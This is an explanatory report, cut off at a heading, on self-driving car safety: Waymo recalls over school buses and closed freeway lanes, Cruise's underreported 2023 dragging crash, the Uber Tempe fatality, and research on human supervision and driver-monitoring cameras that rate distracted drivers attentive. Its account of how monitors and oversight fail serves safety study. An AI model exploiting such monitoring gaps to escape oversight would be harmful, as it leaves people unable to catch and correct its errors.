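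The Austin school district's own count reached 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the road. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a software fix and would file a recall for it. The fix was already in every car by then. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles.

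Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. The company declined to suspend service near Austin's schools. The district had already told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem. These five are weak evidence against the fix, since some may have involved cars that had not yet received it.

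Stronger evidence came a year later. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is confidential and that opening a query is not a finding against the company. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements. It also said it had received no school-bus citations since March, a claim that St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) also reports.

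Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly between November and March. Most of the total would then fall after the fix, and there would still have been no citations since. Citations also undercount violations, because somebody has to see the car or record it, and schools close for the summer.

The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA had up to a year of later incidents to count. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the nine school months that followed, the monthly number would fall from 10 to fewer than 3, a drop of 72%. Even after a drop that large, cars would still be passing stopped school buses illegally.

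### Floods, cones and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected the water and slowed but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where they were likely to meet floods on faster roads. When it filed the recall in May, for 3,791 vehicles, it was still developing a permanent fix. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this incident, whereas the school-bus fault appeared with a single update.

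Freeway construction revealed another old weakness in Waymo's cars. Waymo had tested on freeways for years but began carrying the public on them only in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April this happened five more times. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures.

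On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had not recognised the construction zone, had put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of the zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

These incidents came in clusters, five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area, probably because all the cars ran the same software. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five.

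Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents and began to resume service on 25 June. It had designed the new software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars nevertheless entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three more cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove along the shoulder.

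On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department considered the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" and noted that they had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

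By 17 November Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. In its reply, Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company has gone back to using supervising drivers on freeways, where it plans to keep testing with a trained specialist in the car. This testing will presumably take place outside California for now, since KQED describes the ban as covering testing too.

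Two recalls followed on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo is still working on a remedy. The other covers cars that may stop for a police officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver who loses sight of an officer still remembers the instruction to wait. Waymo finished correcting the hand-signal defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

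Reports disagree about how many cars the November recalls cover, but 4,488 is the better supported figure. NHTSA's notice for the police-signal recall gives 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), and Rivers gives the same number for both recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions 3,871, but that is the number in the June construction-zone recall, which was limited to fifth-generation cars able to use freeways.

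### The Cruise collision of 2023

All these accounts rely heavily on what the developer chooses to report. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is the clearest example of the risk.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

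Cruise found that its software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The software therefore applied its rule for side impacts, which was to pull out of traffic. That is sensible after a scrape with another car, but a car should not move when a person might be under it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and estimated that a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, too few for crash statistics to reveal such a rare fault, but the logs from one collision were enough to explain it.

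Many of Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began to brief officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to show the whole video without explaining it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said that Cruise showed it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

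The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

NHTSA's questions to Waymo about school buses make such omissions harder. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, as well as recordings of any remote assistance. It also asks for displays of the car's planned path beside the paths it predicted for others. Failing to respond fully can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA still depends on Waymo to identify most of the incidents, but it asks how the company first learned of each one, which should show whether Waymo's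 monitoring or an outsider's complaint found it.

### Driving that the developer chose

From October 2020, Tesla deliberately let some cars testing Full Self-Driving roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It allowed this only when the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and every road leading into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Drivers could later choose a profile named "Assertive", whose description mentioned rolling stops.

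State laws require a full stop at stop signs, and in January 2022 NHTSA raised concerns with Tesla about a feature that let its cars roll through them slowly. Within weeks Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars and switched the feature off. The company knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that there was no safety problem, because the car slowed down and continued only when it had a clear view.

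Musk's argument has some merit, since many people drive this way and a computer that checks every approach may do so more safely. However, the conditions depend on what the car detects, so the feature is least safe when the car overlooks a cyclist. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect the cyclist and the cyclist more time to react. Tesla had also made the decision for everyone who used those junctions, although lawmakers had already required a full stop.

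More assertive robotaxi driving is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving noticeably more assertively in San Francisco, and a Waymo manager told the newspaper that this was necessary to operate in such a busy city. A car that waits for a perfect gap holds up the traffic behind it, and one that brakes for every doubtful movement risks a rear-end collision, already the most common kind of injury crash for Waymo. But a pedestrian who expects the cars to yield may step out in front of one, unaware that a recent software update has made it less likely to do so. A more assertive merge usually breaks no written rule, so a regulator can't object to it as easily as to a rolling stop.

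### Who noticed, and how long correction took

The cases follow four patterns: scenes the system was not prepared for, sound rules applied in the wrong situation, faults that return after an update, and behaviour that the developer wanted but others rejected. Some cases fit more than one pattern. In the Bay Area, for instance, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given it the wrong priority, or both.

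| Pattern and case | Who noticed first | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar scene** | | |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Apparently Waymo | Restricted the same day; permanent fix still in development in May |
| Phoenix ramp closures, 2026 | Apparently Waymo | 11 weeks from the first incident to new software in every car |
| **Rule applied wrongly** | | |
| School buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring recorded a case; a video alerted NHTSA | 8 weeks |
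| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Cruise's staff, within hours | 22 days to the permit suspension; about 5 weeks to the recall |
| **Fault that returned** | | |
| School buses after the fix | Austin's school district reported cases in November 2025 | Inquiry still open a year later |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear; California acted before Waymo's wider pause | 6 weeks to the state ban; no software fix yet |
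| **Behaviour the developer chose** | | |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Tesla knew from the start; NHTSA objected | About 15 months |
| More assertive robotaxis | Riders and other road users | No correction ordered |

The quickest response was to restrict where the cars could drive. Waymo did this within a day for floods and again after the May incidents, whereas new software took weeks. A restriction doesn't require anyone to understand the cause, but someone has to decide that a few incidents are enough to justify it. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times over five weeks in October and early November, but freeway service continued. The available accounts don't show whether the company was slow to discover some of those incidents or knew about them and carried on. The first would call for better detection, the second for a stricter rule for suspending service.

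Outsiders are good at noticing when a car does something wrong, but they usually can't tell why. A bus driver can see a Waymo pass the stop arm, but only Waymo's engineers could have traced the error to a change in the prediction method. Waymo could also see its whole fleet, while Austin's school district could see only its own buses. Even so, the district kept finding violations that mattered to the regulator after Waymo was satisfied with its fix.

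Fixing one cause of an unintended behaviour may not prevent the result that concerns the public. Waymo's recall remedy stopped the software from ranking "don't hold up the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus", but a car can still pass a bus for another reason, such as failing to see the stop arm. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that a car passed a bus on 12 January 2026 after receiving assistance from a person in Michigan. Changing the ranking would not necessarily have prevented that. The same may be true of the closed lanes, since Waymo filed a new recall for them instead of reopening the one from June.

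An engineer might therefore say, correctly, that an old fault has gone and a new one has appeared, but the distinction makes no difference to a child getting off the bus. A developer that judged its fix by the result would check whether any car had passed a stopped bus for any reason, and would repeat the check after every later release.

Behaviour that the developer chose is the easiest to change, but it can also last the longest. Tesla needed only a software update to end rolling stops, yet they continued for about 15 months because nobody at the company regarded them as a fault and no outside body had required Tesla to remove them.

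### Why incident files can't supply a rate

Investigators can use a single incident file to explain a failure in detail, but to work out how often it happens, they also need to know how many times the car could have failed and didn't.

The 12 citations in the school-bus recall are for incidents between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in that period, or 1.2 million miles per citation. Hardly any of those miles involved a stopped school bus, so this rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave around one. Twelve citations would be 1.2% of encounters if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.012% if they met 100,000. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate the actual share.

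The number of known incidents also depends on how closely people look for them, and a city where nobody kept a record would appear to have no problem. NHTSA's file began with one media report from Atlanta. Five weeks later the agency was asking about 19 violations in Austin, where the school district had been documenting them. Claims Journal reports six more from Atlanta's schools.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Based on an annual survey of bus drivers, state school transport officials have estimated around 40 million illegal passes in a school year. Waymo says its safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall. Its claim to do better than human drivers may well be right, but checking it would require counting how often Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each encounter stopped school buses, using the same method for both.

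It is also hard to tell how dangerous each incident was. Waymo points out that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall led to a collision. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per incident, and 11 incidents would still pass without one 5% of the time. The real figure is probably far lower, but the absence of collisions in so few incidents does little to establish that.

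### Incidents beside the crash record

Waymo reports 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The school-bus and closed-lane cases are not among the 183 because no one was hurt. Someone might conclude from the incident files alone that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, or from the crash rate alone that the incidents are trivial.

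Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass 200 stopped school buses a year, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. That would be one injured child every five years. Taking all of Waymo's cars off the road to prevent this would almost certainly lead to more injuries, including to children, if people drove the same trips instead. Both numbers are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were several times too low.

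Regulators can usually require a fault to be corrected without removing the fleet. A car can stay stopped for a school bus without losing any of its safety advantage at junctions. Correcting such a fault is a small burden compared with the harm it might do, so a low overall crash rate is a poor reason to leave it alone. It also matters who is at risk, because most of Waymo's safety gain goes to people in ordinary traffic, while an illegal pass endangers children who are relying on the stop arm.

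The crash comparisons by Waymo and by Teoh and colleagues leave out freeways. Waymo's good record on city streets gives some reason to expect careful driving elsewhere, but it contains no evidence about closed freeway lanes, where workers on foot may be a few feet from fast traffic. Human drivers are also dangerous in work zones, where nearly 900 people died in American crashes in 2023. Comparing the two would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers met a lane closure and how often each drove into it. California had repeated closed-lane entries despite an earlier repair, and no comparable crash record to weigh against them.

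## How well people supervise a car that drives itself

In November 2026, Waymo went back to using trained specialists at the wheel on freeways, relying on them to catch what its software missed. Decades of research suggest that people are bad at this job and get worse as the system improves. Reminders and cameras can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers look straight at a hazard and still don't react.

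### Why reliable automation makes supervision harder

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The machine also takes over the routine work that used to keep the person in practice, leaving them with the emergencies, which need the most skill.

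*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends her argument to people who supervise AI agents on a computer. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to driving.

Attention fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge drew on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who found in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. A good driving system makes such signals extremely rare. If the software needs help once every 10,000 miles and a test driver covers 200 miles a shift, the driver has to step in about once every 50 shifts. On the other 49, nothing goes wrong even if the driver watches television, so drivers wrongly learn that they don't need to watch the road.

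Researchers use the term automation complacency for monitoring an automated system less than the task requires. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appeared mainly when people had other things to do at the same time, that it affected experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice didn't prevent it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others, people missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites similar findings from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

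Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone monitored badly. People have to divide their attention, so even someone who checks a very reliable system as often as its record justifies will miss some failures. This is a fair defence of an operator watching several slow industrial processes, but driving is a harder case. Judging by the system's record, an occasional glance seems enough, yet a driver who looks away for three seconds at 45 mph travels about 200 feet. Complacency therefore lowers *h*, the share of errors caught in the override inequality, even among drivers whose habits seem reasonable given their own experience.

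### Experiments on taking back control

Many experiments measure how long people need to resume driving after an alert. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. A car at that speed travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average of just under three seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a device.

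These times matter most for Level 3 systems, which warn the driver. A system that fails to recognise a hazard gives no warning, so the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to respond. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a closed track in 2018. Drivers supervised a car that steered and followed the vehicle ahead without fault for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it.

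Reminders had kept those drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them what the system couldn't do. The most likely explanation is that half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to deal with the object.

People are also more likely to miss a hazard they don't expect, according to laboratory work cited in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one study, half of the short road clips contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of video to judge 80% of the clips correctly, and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. In another study, only 1% of clips contained a hazard, which is still far more often than a supervising driver would meet one, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards.

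Drivers who look away from the road for longer can react more slowly to a hazard even after they look back. The NTSB describes a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which people drove manually while doing a task inside the car. Occasionally a hazard began just as they looked up, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds, which halved the time left to brake or steer, and they crashed more often.

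These experiments are good at isolating causes because the researcher chooses when the hazard appears and what the driver is doing. They are weaker evidence about how people behave over a long driving career. Participants know that someone is watching them and usually suspect that something will happen before the session ends. Some may also be careless in a simulator because it can't hurt them. Victor's track experiment avoids that last problem because the drivers were in a moving car, but it lasted only half an hour. Months of uneventful driving could make drivers expect more strongly that the car will handle hazards.

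### What drivers do on real roads

In field studies, researchers use in-car cameras to record drivers over weeks of ordinary driving. The NTSB cites many studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems were more likely to do something else while driving, such as handle a phone. In some, drivers also looked away from the road for longer. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS followed 20 volunteers for a month, half of them in a Volvo with automated steering and speed control. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as when they started using the system.

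A single laboratory session can't capture that change over time. Twenty volunteers are too few to provide a crash rate, though, and people who know there is a camera in the car may behave better than other drivers.

Measuring crash rates requires much larger samples. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After accounting for differences such as headlights, it found no lower crash rate for the cars with Level 2. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, also found no convincing extra benefit in insurance claims. According to the NTSB, the institute concluded that these systems are conveniences rather than safety features.

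The comparison can rule out a large benefit but not a small one, because drivers may not use their car's Level 2 system much. If the system is on for a fifth of drivers' exposure to crashes and prevents a quarter of crashes during that time, their overall crash rate falls by only 5%. A small harm would be just as hard to detect. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems that track the driver's eyes. It is still evidence against the idea that adding a watchful human to a capable machine automatically combines the strengths of both.

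### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system approached at about 45 mph, with one test driver at the wheel. It hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car.

Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was about 350 feet away. The log published by the NTSB shows why the car didn't brake.

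| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
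| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software relabeled an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, many of them apparently stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it wasn't designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict a crossing from their continuous movement.

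At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then held back its braking for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless stops, and it expected the test driver to handle real emergencies. When the second ended, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

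Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking, the best-known detail of the crash. Uber also limited how hard the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

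The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test organisation, Thatcham Research, also tested a standard car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had removed a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention and relied on the driver instead.

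### What the driver was doing, and what Uber knew

Before the crash, the test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been on a public road for 39 minutes, and the car had been moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted five seconds, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

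On her previous lap of the route, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in the adjacent lane, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That estimate looks cautious. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop but only about 70 feet, which it covered in 1.1 seconds before braking, so the driver could have started braking nearly a second later. But no driver can press the pedal fully in an instant. The police visibility test was also generous, because the officer who spotted a stand-in pedestrian from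 637 feet was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

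Uber had not identified the problem when it selected and trained the driver. She had completed a three-week course that included practice with motorised dummies that moved into the road. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

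Uber had also recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, who entered notes on a tablet, which freed staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. The second person's main task was recording data, but the NTSB points out that this person could also have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of their duties. The driver probably would not have watched a show for half an hour with a colleague in the car.

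Uber had trained the driver, banned phone use in a written policy and put a camera in every car, but the driver was not watching the road as the car approached Herzberg.

### Drivers whom the camera rated attentive

Many newer cars use a camera to track where the driver is looking. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways while such a camera monitors the driver.

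In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a freeway, and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds, while the car covered about 550 feet, his eyes moved as follows:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
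| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second in total, but the camera system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Ford's software counted a driver as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for about 96% of the time without ever triggering an alert.

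The car had few other safeguards. Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it might otherwise brake for a sign or a bridge. Ford told investigators that it would not expect its emergency braking to respond in such conditions either. The owner's manual did not specifically mention either limitation. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes, and the road was clearly visible for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

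At 3:16 a.m. in a Philadelphia work zone, a Ford doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph limit hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver and that she was probably using her phone. The camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car, with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera sat below that point and couldn't see the phone, so the software recorded a person reading it as watching the road.

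These crashes show that the monitoring could fail in two specific ways, but not how often it did. Federal crash reports don't show that either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes with Level 2 systems in use, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed a few dozen. But Tesla's cars report many crashes to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. A comparison of the two companies' totals would mostly reflect how they find out about crashes, which adds to the problems already described in Tesla's safety statistics.

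### What better supervision has achieved

The best argument for having drivers supervise a self-driving car is that trained ones do prevent crashes while the system is immature. In 2020 Waymo published direct evidence of this from 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained drivers in 2019. Engineers simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and found that the takeovers had prevented 29 contacts, about one for every 210,000 miles. The company ran the simulations itself, and many of the contacts would have been minor.

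It doesn't show what share of dangerous errors the drivers caught. Waymo's data also include 18 actual contacts, but in many of them another road user hit the Waymo, and no test driver could have done much to prevent it. Drivers can also cause harm by stepping in. In one incident before the Tempe crash, an Uber test driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The takeover may still have been the right choice, since a head-on collision would have been worse.

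Attention reminders also change drivers' behaviour. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered nearly 3,900 warnings. The rate at which warnings escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64% after the first week. The drivers had learned to respond sooner, but the drop in escalations doesn't show whether they were paying more attention or had learned how little the system required of them.

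Stricter camera rules would close some of the gaps in Ford's system. To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a car must warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, and also when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the cumulative limit. The rules also cover a phone held high on the wheel. The European Union has required some form of distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, although the NTSB first asked for one in 2020 and called for mandatory monitoring again this year.

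More warnings might not have prevented the crash in San Antonio. Ford's system alerted the driver 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before it, and each time he soon went back to the screen. A warning leaves the decision with a driver who is already distracted. Slowing the car after repeated lapses would be more forceful, but Ford's system does so only when a driver keeps ignoring the same series of alerts.

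Shorter shifts are sensible protection against tiredness, but the cases here suggest they do little to prevent complacency. After the Tempe crash, Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two. The Tempe driver had started her shift nearly two and a half hours before the crash but had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators ruled out fatigue. The San Antonio crash came 26 minutes after the driver started the car, and Victor's drivers hit the object after half an hour, so a limit short enough to prevent such lapses would leave hardly any time for driving.

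Uber also brought back the second crew member and installed a camera that, when the driver looked away for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the failures of oversight, but it had no measurements of how much attention improved. If two crew members each missed 30% of the software's errors independently, only 9% would get past both. The real gain is probably smaller, because both people watch the same dull road and each may rely on the other.

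Uber also resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. At that speed, and with the same braking, the car in Tempe would have needed about 23 feet to stop instead of 70. A driver coming out of the curve would have had more than six seconds before reaching Herzberg, enough time to look at a phone for five seconds, look up and still stop.

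## What remote assistance can and cannot correct

A remote assistance agent answers requests from cars one at a time, so the agent doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving as a supervising driver does. Remote assistance works well when the software detects that a scene is ambiguous and the car can wait for an answer. It can't help with a hazard that the software has missed, and a wrong answer can send a safely stopped car into danger.

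### How a car asks for help

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote agents for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request.

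The driving software sends a request to a remote agent when it meets an ambiguous scene, such as cones in an unusual arrangement. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car may send a request as an extra precaution even when the software could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.

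The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can tell the car which lane is closed by cones, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one example, a Waymo had to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the agent guided the car onto a private driveway, which it would normally avoid.

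The driving software remains in control while the remote agent considers a question, and it usually resolves the situation before the agent answers. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the current scene and can follow it, delay it or reject it. Waymo describes a car that didn't immediately take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If advice can't get a stopped car moving, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

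Other companies have the software propose a plan first. A Motional car stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest something else, such as two lane changes to get round a crowded pick-up area. May Mobility's agents approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Approving a plan is presumably quicker than drawing one, but it may also make agents more likely to accept a bad plan.

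### Where advice ends and driving begins

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car in real time. All seven companies that replied to Markey said their software normally does the driving. But as a last resort, Tesla's agents can take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

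Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 29 feet in that time at 65 mph but only about 4 feet at 10 mph, so Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving removes much of the danger.

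An agent who only gives advice can still decide what the car does next. A single word was enough in Austin.

### The wrong answer in Austin

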